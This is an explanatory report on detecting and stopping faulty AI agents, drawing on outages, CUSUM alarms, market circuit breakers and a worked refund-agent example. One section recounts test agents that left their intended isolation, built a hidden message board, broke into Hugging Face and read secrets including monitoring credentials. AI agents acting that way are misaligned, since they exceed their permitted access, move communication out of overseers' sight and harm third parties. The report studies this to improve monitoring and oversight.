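The number of patches had grown. According to Stanciuc, Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. In The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), the head of technology at a security company says that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. In *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026), the bank's chief executive also attributes recent glitches to real-time security patching.

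But patches don't explain all of the outages. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the FAA's trouble began when work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded an older system with data. Chase blamed a "software bug", Apple blamed an internal update, and officials described the outages as separate. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the company's outage to a hidden Windows defect that appeared when planned maintenance, redirected traffic and peak demand coincided. Endicott's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that the defect had gone unnoticed for months. A trial on a small share of traffic would probably have missed it, because it appeared only under heavy load. In early December, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* still said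 only that patching "appears" to have been the cause.

Even where hurried patches were to blame, waiting might not have been safer. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that staff don't always have time to test every update, and that attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. He compares the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. One compromise is to hurry only the most urgent patches. A researcher quoted by The Straits Times said attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%. But a flaw is counted among these only after someone has used it in an attack.

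The refund shop would face a milder version of this choice. Once staff find the mistake in the policy document, they will want to send a corrected version to every copy of the agent at once, but that version could contain a new mistake. If the shop restores the previous document first, it can release the correction in stages.

### Legitimate surges

Caps can also block legitimate surges. Suppose a manufacturer warns that a heater can catch fire, and customers make 400 valid claims an hour for large refunds. Over eight hours, the bucket lets 1,000 through and holds up the other 2,200. The payment counter shows the same pattern as when the faulty agent paid all 400 requests.

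The usual reply is that actions over the cap can wait in a queue for a person to approve. AWS similarly suggests sending persistent failures to human review queues instead of returning errors. For the shop, when the bucket is empty, the agent should delay the refund and tell the customer so, rather than refuse it.

Staff can't read every refund in the queue, because 300 join it each hour and the team can read only six. The team could instead read a random 12 in two hours. If 80% of the refunds were wrong, as in the earlier fault, the sample would almost certainly include a wrong one. If all 12 are valid claims for the heater, a manager can raise the refill rate to 400 an hour for the rest of the day. The check would not rule out a smaller fault, since 12 correct files are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 22%. A manager who raises the cap accepts that risk so that customers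 don't have to wait.

Approval also depends on what the reviewer can see. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. A reviewer who sees only "refund $340, agent recommends payment" has much the same problem. The screen would need to show the order, the rule the agent applied and how many other refunds in the queue depend on that rule.

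## Detecting a repeated failure and measuring the delay

Caps and staged releases slow the growth of exposure, but exposure keeps growing until someone notices the fault. With the faulty policy document in place, the refund agent makes 450 more wrong decisions an hour than usual. If the shop takes a day to notice, that adds up to 10,800 extra wrong decisions.

### The parts of detection latency

Detection latency has four parts:

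**detection latency = time until the effect is visible + time until something records it + time until an alarm goes off + time until someone understands the alarm**

How soon the shop can see an effect depends on where it looks. A checker who knows the correct refund rules could spot a wrong refusal in the agent's decision log straight away, whereas the customer may wait two weeks before complaining. Recording can take minutes, as with the slow log system in Sachto's example, or days, if a complaint arrives on Friday evening and sits in an inbox until Monday. The alarm adds time because the agent makes mistakes on ordinary days too, so the shop needs to see several errors before it can tell a fault from chance. Then someone has to read the alarm and realise that the errors share a cause.

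Shortening one part of the delay does little if another part is much longer. Suppose the checks and the alarm together take an hour, but the alarm goes out by email at 6 pm and nobody reads it until 8 the next morning. The agent makes 6,300 more wrong decisions overnight. Halving the time for the checks and the alarm would have prevented only 225.

### What each signal catches

The shop can watch for trouble in several places. The delays below are rough estimates for a business of this kind.

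| Signal | Likely delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| System errors, such as crashes and failed payments | Seconds or minutes | Wrong actions that the software carries out successfully |
| Quality checks on a sample of decisions | Hours | Rare errors, and errors the checker would also make |
| Outcome measures, such as the share of requests refused | Hours or days | Errors that cancel out or resemble normal variation |
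| Complaints | Days or weeks | Errors that people don't notice or that benefit them |

System errors are a good way to detect a failure when a service stops working entirely. In December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring service that brought down much of its infrastructure for about three hours. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*, the company detected and identified the problem within minutes. But an agent that refunds the wrong customer or gets stuck in a loop of successful calls produces no system error.

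A large fault can leave outcome measures unchanged. Suppose the agent normally refuses 2,000 of its 10,000 requests an hour. If the faulty document makes it wrongly refuse 225 customers it would normally pay, and wrongly pay 225 it would normally refuse, it still refuses 2,000. Counting refusals separately for each product or policy rule would help, because the two kinds of error are less likely to cancel out within one rule.

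Complaints arrive late, but they can reveal problems that nobody at the shop thought to check for. If the shop relies on them alone and customers wait two weeks to complain, an agent working around the clock will make about 151,000 extra wrong decisions before complaints start to rise.

### CUSUM

Suppose the shop checks a random 1% of decisions, or 100 an hour. On average, it will find 0.5 errors an hour before the fault and 5 an hour after it. Most hourly samples after the fault will look bad, but some will contain only two or three errors. Without the fault, a sample will still contain three or more errors about once every three days.

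CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, deals with this by keeping a running total of the excess errors. It updates the total every hour:

**new total = max(0, old total + errors found − errors normally expected − k)**

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold, h. The constant k is a small allowance that pulls the total down in ordinary hours, so only a lasting increase can push it up. The formula also keeps the total from falling below zero. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that a negative total only means that recent results look normal. If the shop let the total go negative, a quiet month would push it well below zero, and the next fault would take longer to set off the alarm.

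Bourazas sets k at half the increase the shop wants to detect, which would be 2.25 here. That rule suits measurements that vary evenly around their average. For small counts, the best value is (5 − 0.5) / ln(5 / 0.5) − 0.5, or about 1.45. The shop can round this to 1.5, so each hour it adds the number of errors found and subtracts 2.

Suppose the checkers find 3, 3 and 4 errors in the first three hours after the upload. The total goes from 0 to 1, then 2, then 4. An alarm set at 2 goes off after the second hour, and one set at 4 after the third.

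### Two alarm thresholds compared

People usually judge a threshold by its average run length, which the statistical software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before the alarm goes off. A good threshold has a long average run length when nothing is wrong and a short one during a fault. For counts like these, the shop can calculate it from the probability of moving from each possible total to every other in an hour. Lucas published this method in 1985, and Knoth provides software for it in *pois.cusum.arl*. The results below assume that a fault begins at the start of an hour, with the total at zero, and that checkers finish each hour's sample by the end of that hour.

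| | Alarm at 2 | Alarm at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 22 days | 5 years |
| Average delay if the error rate rises to 5% | 1.3 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Extra wrong decisions during that delay | about 600 | about 850 |
| Average delay if the error rate rises only to 1% | 43 hours | 22 days |
| Extra wrong decisions during that delay | about 2,100 | about 27,000 |

For the faulty policy document, the higher threshold delays detection by about 34 minutes and allows about 260 more wrong decisions, but it cuts false alarms from about 17 a year to one every five years. An alarm triggered by five errors in the latest hour would be about as fast, at 1.8 hours, but would give a false alarm every eight months.

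The choice is harder for a small fault. One that doubles the error rate, to 1%, adds only 50 wrong decisions an hour, but with the higher threshold it would run for about three weeks and cause about 27,000 wrong decisions, more than 30 times as many as the larger fault. The shop could run a second CUSUM with a smaller k to detect small increases, though it would take longer to react.

The right threshold also depends on what happens when the alarm goes off. Seventeen false alarms a year are a minor nuisance if a staff member spends 20 minutes looking into each one, but if the alarm automatically suspends the agent, each false alarm holds up thousands of customers.

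These figures are probably optimistic because they assume that errors on ordinary days are independent. If those errors come in clusters, false alarms will be more frequent than the table shows. The figures also require the shop to check 100 decisions an hour, which would take about 17 times as many reviewers as it has. At six files an hour, reviewers would find their second wrong decision after 6.7 hours on average, and by then the document would have caused 3,000 errors.

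An AI model could do the checking, but if it shared some of the agent's mistakes and missed half of the errors, the alarm with the lower threshold would go off after 3.4 hours instead of 1.3.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards in an environment it intended to isolate from the internet.

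The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages in an internal service for downloading software packages. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages this way and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

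OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives enough dates to separate what the agents did from what the company noticed. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for others | Nobody noticed |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
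| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made the service unavailable | After an alert on 5 July, responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the service offline to rebuild it |
| 7–8 July | Agents regained internet access and started a new message board on 8 July | Cybersecurity tests had resumed on 7 July |
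| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of its servers | Nobody noticed |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI blocked all new runs of the test and connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face |

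Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. The alert that led to the discovery came eight days and seven hours later, when the break-in had been over for almost a week. The delay was 68 days when measured from the first message in May.

The alert on 19 July flagged unusual requests involving access permissions inside OpenAI, which the technical report treats as separate from the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI therefore learned what its agents had done partly because separate activity triggered an alert and partly because Hugging Face had kept good records.

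After the alert, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

### Missing signals and misjudged ones

During the attack on Hugging Face, the main problem was the lack of a warning. OpenAI had software that checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors did not run on the tests involved. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It expanded that monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the estimate doesn't show how quickly the software would detect a different kind of failure.

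OpenAI had warning signs in May and June but misjudged them. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The responders correctly worked out that agents in the test were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network, but they let the run continue. ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so suspicious network activity may have looked like part of the assignment.

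Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack. The attack came from tests that started later, and the model that led it had trained while agents could use the message board. But stopping the run would have given people time to ask why agents in separate tests could talk to each other.

The response on 5 July shows how an organisation can fix a fault without understanding it. The outage got attention quickly because the service had stopped working. Responders made sensible repairs to one break-in: they removed a shared login, blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator access, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But according to the technical report, the leaders responsible did not recognise the importance of the message board, even though one team had seen an agent using it in May and on-call staff had traced it in June. The agents were back on the internet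 just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the May observation and the June alert as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the blog post published the same day it wrote "should have".

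More monitoring would have helped in July, but it would probably have helped less in June, when the difficulty was deciding what an alert meant. Extra monitors can make that decision harder if they produce many more alerts for the same few people to read.

### OpenAI's 30-minute target

In August 2026, OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert "within 30 minutes after concerning activity is surfaced" by its monitoring system (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

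The first limit is measured from when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, not from when the agent first does something wrong. A monitor that takes three days to notice a problem and then sends an alert in 20 minutes meets the target. To show how much its detection latency has fallen, OpenAI would also need to report the time from the first wrong action to detection.

The limit on the response more directly addresses the mistake of 27 June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a serious alert leads to a pause unless staff can show nothing is wrong. If OpenAI had applied that rule to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, the test would have paused by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

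OpenAI estimates that this kind of monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, although the figure varies widely between tasks. A shop checking routine refunds might reasonably check a smaller sample.

For the refund agent, two 30-minute steps would allow up to 450 more wrong decisions after the monitor flagged the fault. With the lower CUSUM threshold, the total from upload to pause would be about 1,050, compared with 3,600 in the original eight-hour example. More than half of the remaining delay would come from collecting enough evidence.

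### Partial faults at Anthropic in 2025

The agents in OpenAI's test did things that look alarming once someone reads about them. Anthropic had a different problem in August and September 2025, when three software bugs made some of its Claude models' answers worse. Claude kept working, and most answers were fine.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for a different purpose. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers made this error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A faulty server setting introduced on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another change in late August exposed a bug in the software that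 helps choose the next word, so the model sometimes discarded the most likely one.

Users noticed the problem before Anthropic understood it. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status notice from 9 September, states that the company opened an incident the previous week, about a month after the first bug appeared. In the notice, Anthropic also thanks users for the detailed reports that helped engineers isolate the bugs.

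Anthropic was slow both to detect the decline and to trace its causes. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which protected users but made the bugs harder to reproduce. The reports were confusing because the bugs had different symptoms and affected different models and hardware. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as writing that the reports "didn't point to any single cause". Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's change.

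In the refund example, a fault that affects only some decisions could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a routing error affects 0.8% of the shop's decisions and makes one in ten of those wrong. That adds eight wrong decisions an hour, which raises the errors in the 1% sample from 0.5 to 0.58 an hour. The more sensitive CUSUM alarm would go off about every 12 days instead of every 22, and staff would have little reason to think the first few alarms were real. If the error spread to 16% of decisions, the same alarm would go off after about five hours.

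The shop would do better to group its checks by server. On the misconfigured servers, 10% of decisions would be wrong, compared with 0.5% elsewhere. The sample would include less than one decision an hour from those servers, but it would still find two errors there in about 25 hours on average. A healthy group of that size would produce one error every 250 hours. However, watching 20 groups separately gives the shop 20 chances of a false alarm. The shop would also have to think of grouping by server and record which server handled each decision.

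After the incident, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests and decided to run them continuously on the systems that customers use. It still had trouble detecting the problem the following spring, when the three changes lowered the quality of Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, and that early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

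One of the 2026 faults made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments made the fault hard for staff to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most of their own sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Another change, an instruction to keep answers short, caused a 3% drop in one measure, which Anthropic found only when it ran a broader set of tests during the investigation. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public.

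Programmers who use Claude Code usually see its work and can complain when it gets worse. A user quoted by InfoQ (2026) said that drops in quality are obvious in interactive use, where people can correct the model as they go, but that automated work is riskier. The refund agent is closer to automated work. Each customer sees one decision and has no earlier ones to compare it with, so the shop can't expect its customers to notice a gradual decline as Anthropic's did.

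## What stock market halts show about stopping automated systems

Detecting a fault limits the damage only if someone or something then stops the agents. Stock exchanges have had automatic stops since the late 1980s, so there is a long record of how they perform. There is also a detailed account of a company that took 45 minutes to stop its own software.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about 10% of trading in American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its systems sent millions of unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

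The system was a router that split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg did this too, and stopped once it had counted enough shares to fill the order. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counting step to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, if anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

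In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace the old Power Peg code, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The gradual installation probably tested very little, because orders that used the new code did not arrive until the program started.

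From about 8:01 am, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The software had recorded the fault before it did any harm, so all of the remaining delay came from raising an alarm and understanding it.

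When trading opened at 9:30, seven of Knight's servers worked correctly, but the eighth began sending orders without stopping. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades for each order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight's staff searched for the cause while the router kept running. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers, which then began sending unwanted orders too. Restoring the previous version would have been a sensible first step with the refund agent, but at Knight the previous version contained the fault. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. The SEC found that staff had no clear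 guidance on when to disconnect it.

### The controls Knight lacked

Most of the missing controls were simple. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, although another part of its software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when its output looked abnormal.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The positions eventually reached $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second. Senior staff could see them growing on a monitoring screen when the market opened, but the screen did not show the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

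Knight had a smaller accident the previous October, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand". A reviewer makes the same mistake by paying one wrongly refused refund and closing the case.

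Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule. The rule had been in force for about a year. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

### Limits on brokers, stocks and the whole market

Several kinds of control now apply, each at a different point between a trader's computer and the market as a whole.

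| Control | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Broker limits (US) | An order breaks the broker's limits on credit, capital, price or size, or looks like a duplicate | The broker's system blocks the order |
| Single-stock price bands (US) | The price reaches 5% above or below its recent average for large stocks, or 10% for most others | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
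| Market-wide halts (US) | The S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide closure (US) | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading stops for the day |
| Kill functionality (EU) | A person at the trading firm decides to use it | The firm cancels any or all of its orders that have not yet gone through |

The broker limits come from Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule lets each broker choose its own thresholds for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and requires the broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply.

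Price bands apply to one stock at a time. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the committee of exchanges that runs them, gives the formula:

**price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)**

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. If a large stock has a reference price of $25, it can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. The percentages in the table apply to stocks above $3. Cheaper stocks have wider bands, and the bands for large stocks double in the last 25 minutes of the day. Because the reference price follows recent trades, a stock can fall a long way without a pause if it falls slowly.

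The band is usually enough without a pause. In 2025, prices reached the edge of a band 97,195 times, and only 10,763 of those (11%) led to a pause. In the rest, somebody traded at that price or withdrew the order within 15 seconds.

Market-wide halts stop trading in every stock at once. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the 7% and 13% halts can each happen once a day and only between 9:30 am and 3:25 pm, while the 20% closure can happen at any time. Traders can still cancel orders during a halt. After the halt, the exchange reopens each stock with an auction, which collects the waiting orders and sets one price for them.

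Exchanges also had to decide what to do when few people are at work. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that the major American exchanges were starting overnight sessions on 6 December 2026. For these sessions, the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows price bands of 20% with no automatic pauses. An exchange can still choose to halt a stock, but the halt then lasts until the overnight session ends. The SEC reasoned that trading should resume when more buyers and sellers are likely to be present.

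Since 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that use trading algorithms in the European Union to have kill functionality, which means they must be able to cancel their outstanding orders immediately, at one exchange or at all of them. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so they can cut off one program without stopping the rest. Cancelling outstanding orders does not reverse completed trades, and at Knight it would have achieved little unless somebody also stopped the router from sending new orders.

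### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the joint report by the two US regulators that investigated. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began an automated sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion.

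The program was set to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and began trading them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had previously taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. CME Group, the exchange's owner, reports that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause and climbed more than 40 points after it. The regulators concluded that the pause gave buyers time to return. The fund company's program, which had started the trouble, kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were already rising, so the pause seems to have helped without stopping the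 program. But this is only one case, and prices might have turned at about that point anyway.

Other pauses made things worse. Many trading firms had set their own systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data was real. Each firm had good reason, but so many stopped at about the same time that some stocks had almost no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger that day.

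### More than a thousand halts in one morning

The SEC and the exchanges responded with automatic pauses for single stocks, which developed into the price bands. On 24 August 2015, the bands caused a different problem, mainly in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. The price of an ETF should stay close to the value of the shares in it.

On the morning of August 24, safeguards against a sell-off kept nearly half of the securities that ETFs held from trading when the NYSE opened. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that ETF prices then fell rapidly and set off 1,278 trading halts. ETFs accounted for more than 1,000 of the day's halts, or about 85%, according to an estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

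It was hard to tell what an ETF was worth when so many of its underlying shares weren't trading. One safeguard had removed information traders needed to keep prices steady, and the resulting price swings triggered a second safeguard. The late openings probably weren't the whole cause, since the SEC also found extreme volatility in a fund that tracks shares listed on Nasdaq, a separate exchange. The price-band system treated what was largely one event as more than a thousand separate ones.

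### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in its main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January, it fell 5% within about 15 minutes of the opening, then reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

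The American policy of halting trading lasted longer. As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% and triggered a 15-minute halt on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020. It never reached the 13% threshold. On the first three days, the index closed below its level at the halt, down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0%. On the fourth, it recovered slightly to close down 5.2%.

A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. Exchanges run the halts, so the group was partly assessing its own members' work. Nobody can rerun 16 March without a halt to see whether the index would have fallen further. The closing prices don't prove that the halts failed either, because halts are meant to give people time to think rather than to hold prices up.

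South Korea has halted trading much more often. On 29 July 2026, its exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes after the main index fell more than 8%. It was the eighth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). About an hour and a half earlier, the exchange had suspended only computer-driven "program trading" for five minutes, as Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026) reports, but this did not prevent the full halt. Investors were selling because they doubted that spending on AI would pay off, and pausing program trading did not change that. The exchange halted all trading again on 6 November during another fall in technology shares, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

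### The magnet effect

After China suspended its circuit breaker, the regulator said the mechanism had produced a "magnet effect". When traders expect a halt, those who want to sell may rush to do so before trading stops. Their selling pushes the price towards the threshold and makes the halt more likely.

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, uses a mathematical model to show how this could happen. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, reaches a similar result. In their model, a halt closes the market for the rest of the day, so investors who have borrowed to buy shares want to reduce their holdings before trading stops. This makes the price more likely to hit the threshold as it approaches it.

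Evidence from real markets is mixed on whether price limits have a magnet effect, in which prices speed up as they approach the limit. Cho and colleagues (2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where no stock could move more than 7% in a day. They found the effect near the upper limit but only weak evidence of it near the lower one, whereas panic selling would suggest the opposite. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a stock that hit its limit went into a short auction and then resumed normal trading.

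How long traders expect to be locked out may explain some of the difference. A Spanish trader who missed the chance to sell would get another within minutes, while a Chinese trader who waited past the 7% threshold had to hold the shares overnight. The gap between thresholds probably matters too. When the Chinese market reopened after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close it for the day. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and reaching the second brings only another 15-minute halt. These comparisons don't prove either explanation, because a market about to hit a threshold is usually falling fast for other reasons.

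A refund agent would not normally have information showing that it was close to a threshold, but its customers might. If the shop announced that refunds would stop once the daily total reached a certain amount, people with doubtful claims would have a reason to send them in early.

### How far the comparison holds for agents

Market-wide halts depend on a public price that changes within seconds of a problem. The refund shop has no comparable signal. With the faulty policy document in place, its agent could refuse the usual number of customers and pay out the usual amount while making ten times as many wrong decisions.

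Even in markets, prices are a poor way to detect a fault in one firm's software. Of the 154 stocks that Knight traded by mistake, the SEC identified 37 in which the price moved more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half the trading. Price bands would probably have missed many of the others. Knight's own order counts were a better signal, because a few hundred orders were going into its router and millions were coming out.

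Such internal checks need no public price, so a shop can copy them. Besides ignoring repeated payments, its payment system could reject any refund larger than what the customer paid, much as a price band rejects trades outside a set range. These checks would stop an agent stuck in a loop or one that had misread an amount. They would not catch the errors caused by the faulty policy document, because the agent made one decision per request, for a normal amount, but about the wrong customers.

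An exchange can also stop everyone's trading in a stock, because all the orders go through systems that it or other exchanges control. A shop can similarly stop its own agents from issuing refunds, as long as every refund goes through its payment system. It loses that power when the agents act on other companies' systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face could lock them out, but only OpenAI could stop the test.

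Because its transactions are standardised, a broker can easily add up its positions in dollars and compare the total with a limit. Agents' actions are harder to add up, since a wrongly paid refund, an insulting email and a false fraud marker have no common unit. Even with separate caps for different kinds of harm, some harms would fit none of them.

The biggest difference is that a market can recover by itself during a pause, because buyers notice the low prices and return. An agent with a faulty document will make the same mistakes after a 15-minute pause. In that time, 2,500 requests would build up and the shop's review team would read one or two files, with at most a 10% chance of finding a wrong decision. If the agent then restarted automatically, it would work through the waiting requests and make about 125 wrong decisions that the pause had only postponed. The timed restart is therefore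 the part of a market halt that is least suited to agents. The shop should restart the agent only after someone has found the cause or at least ruled out the likely ones.

However, a short pause would do less harm to the shop than to a market. Share prices can change a lot in 15 minutes, but few customers would notice a refund arriving 15 minutes late. The shop can therefore stop its agent on weaker evidence than an exchange would need, provided it has enough staff to investigate each time.

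Knight's case is the clearest guide because the problem was the company's own software rather than frightened investors. Its staff tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading, and one of their repairs made the damage grow faster. A shop that stopped its agent first could look for the cause without issuing more wrong refunds. Stopping it first requires a limit that acts directly on the payment system and a written rule for when staff should disconnect the agent.

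A shop with several automated systems also has to consider how stopping one affects the others. Suppose the refund agent stops and its customers turn to the general support agent, which can offer store credit. The extra requests might trip that agent's limit too, or the agent might give credit to people who are owed nothing. Stock market safeguards similarly disrupted one another on 24 August 2015, as each followed its own rules. Before relying on a stop, the shop would need to know where the stopped work will go.

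## Setting circuit breakers for agents and deciding who may stop them

A market halt ends after a set time. Software circuit breakers also use a timer, but when it runs out they let a few requests through to test whether the problem has ended.

### The three states of a breaker

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes the usual design, a program that sits between an application and a service it depends on. Its states are named after those of an electrical circuit, which carries current only when closed.

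1. While the breaker is closed, every request goes through, and the breaker counts failures.
2. If the count reaches a threshold within a set time window, the breaker opens. Requests now fail immediately without reaching the service, and a cool-down timer starts.
3. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial requests through.
4. If a set number of trials in a row succeed, the breaker closes and the count returns to zero. If any trial fails, the breaker opens again and the timer restarts.

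AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* gives example circuit breaker settings for agents. The breaker opens when 50% of requests fail within 60 seconds or five requests in a row time out, and it tries again every 30 seconds.

This works well for a payment service that crashes and recovers, because the crash produces errors that the breaker can count and the service may be working again half a minute later. The refund shop's faulty policy document, however, causes no system errors and is still wrong after the cool-down.

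The breaker's weak point is the signal it needs to detect wrong decisions. If something could flag every wrong decision immediately, a breaker that opened at five failures in 30 seconds would stop the agent after about 75 seconds and ten wrong decisions. It would also open by chance about every five days, because the 50 errors the agent makes in an ordinary hour sometimes cluster. AWS's 50% threshold would never open the breaker, because only 5% of decisions are wrong.

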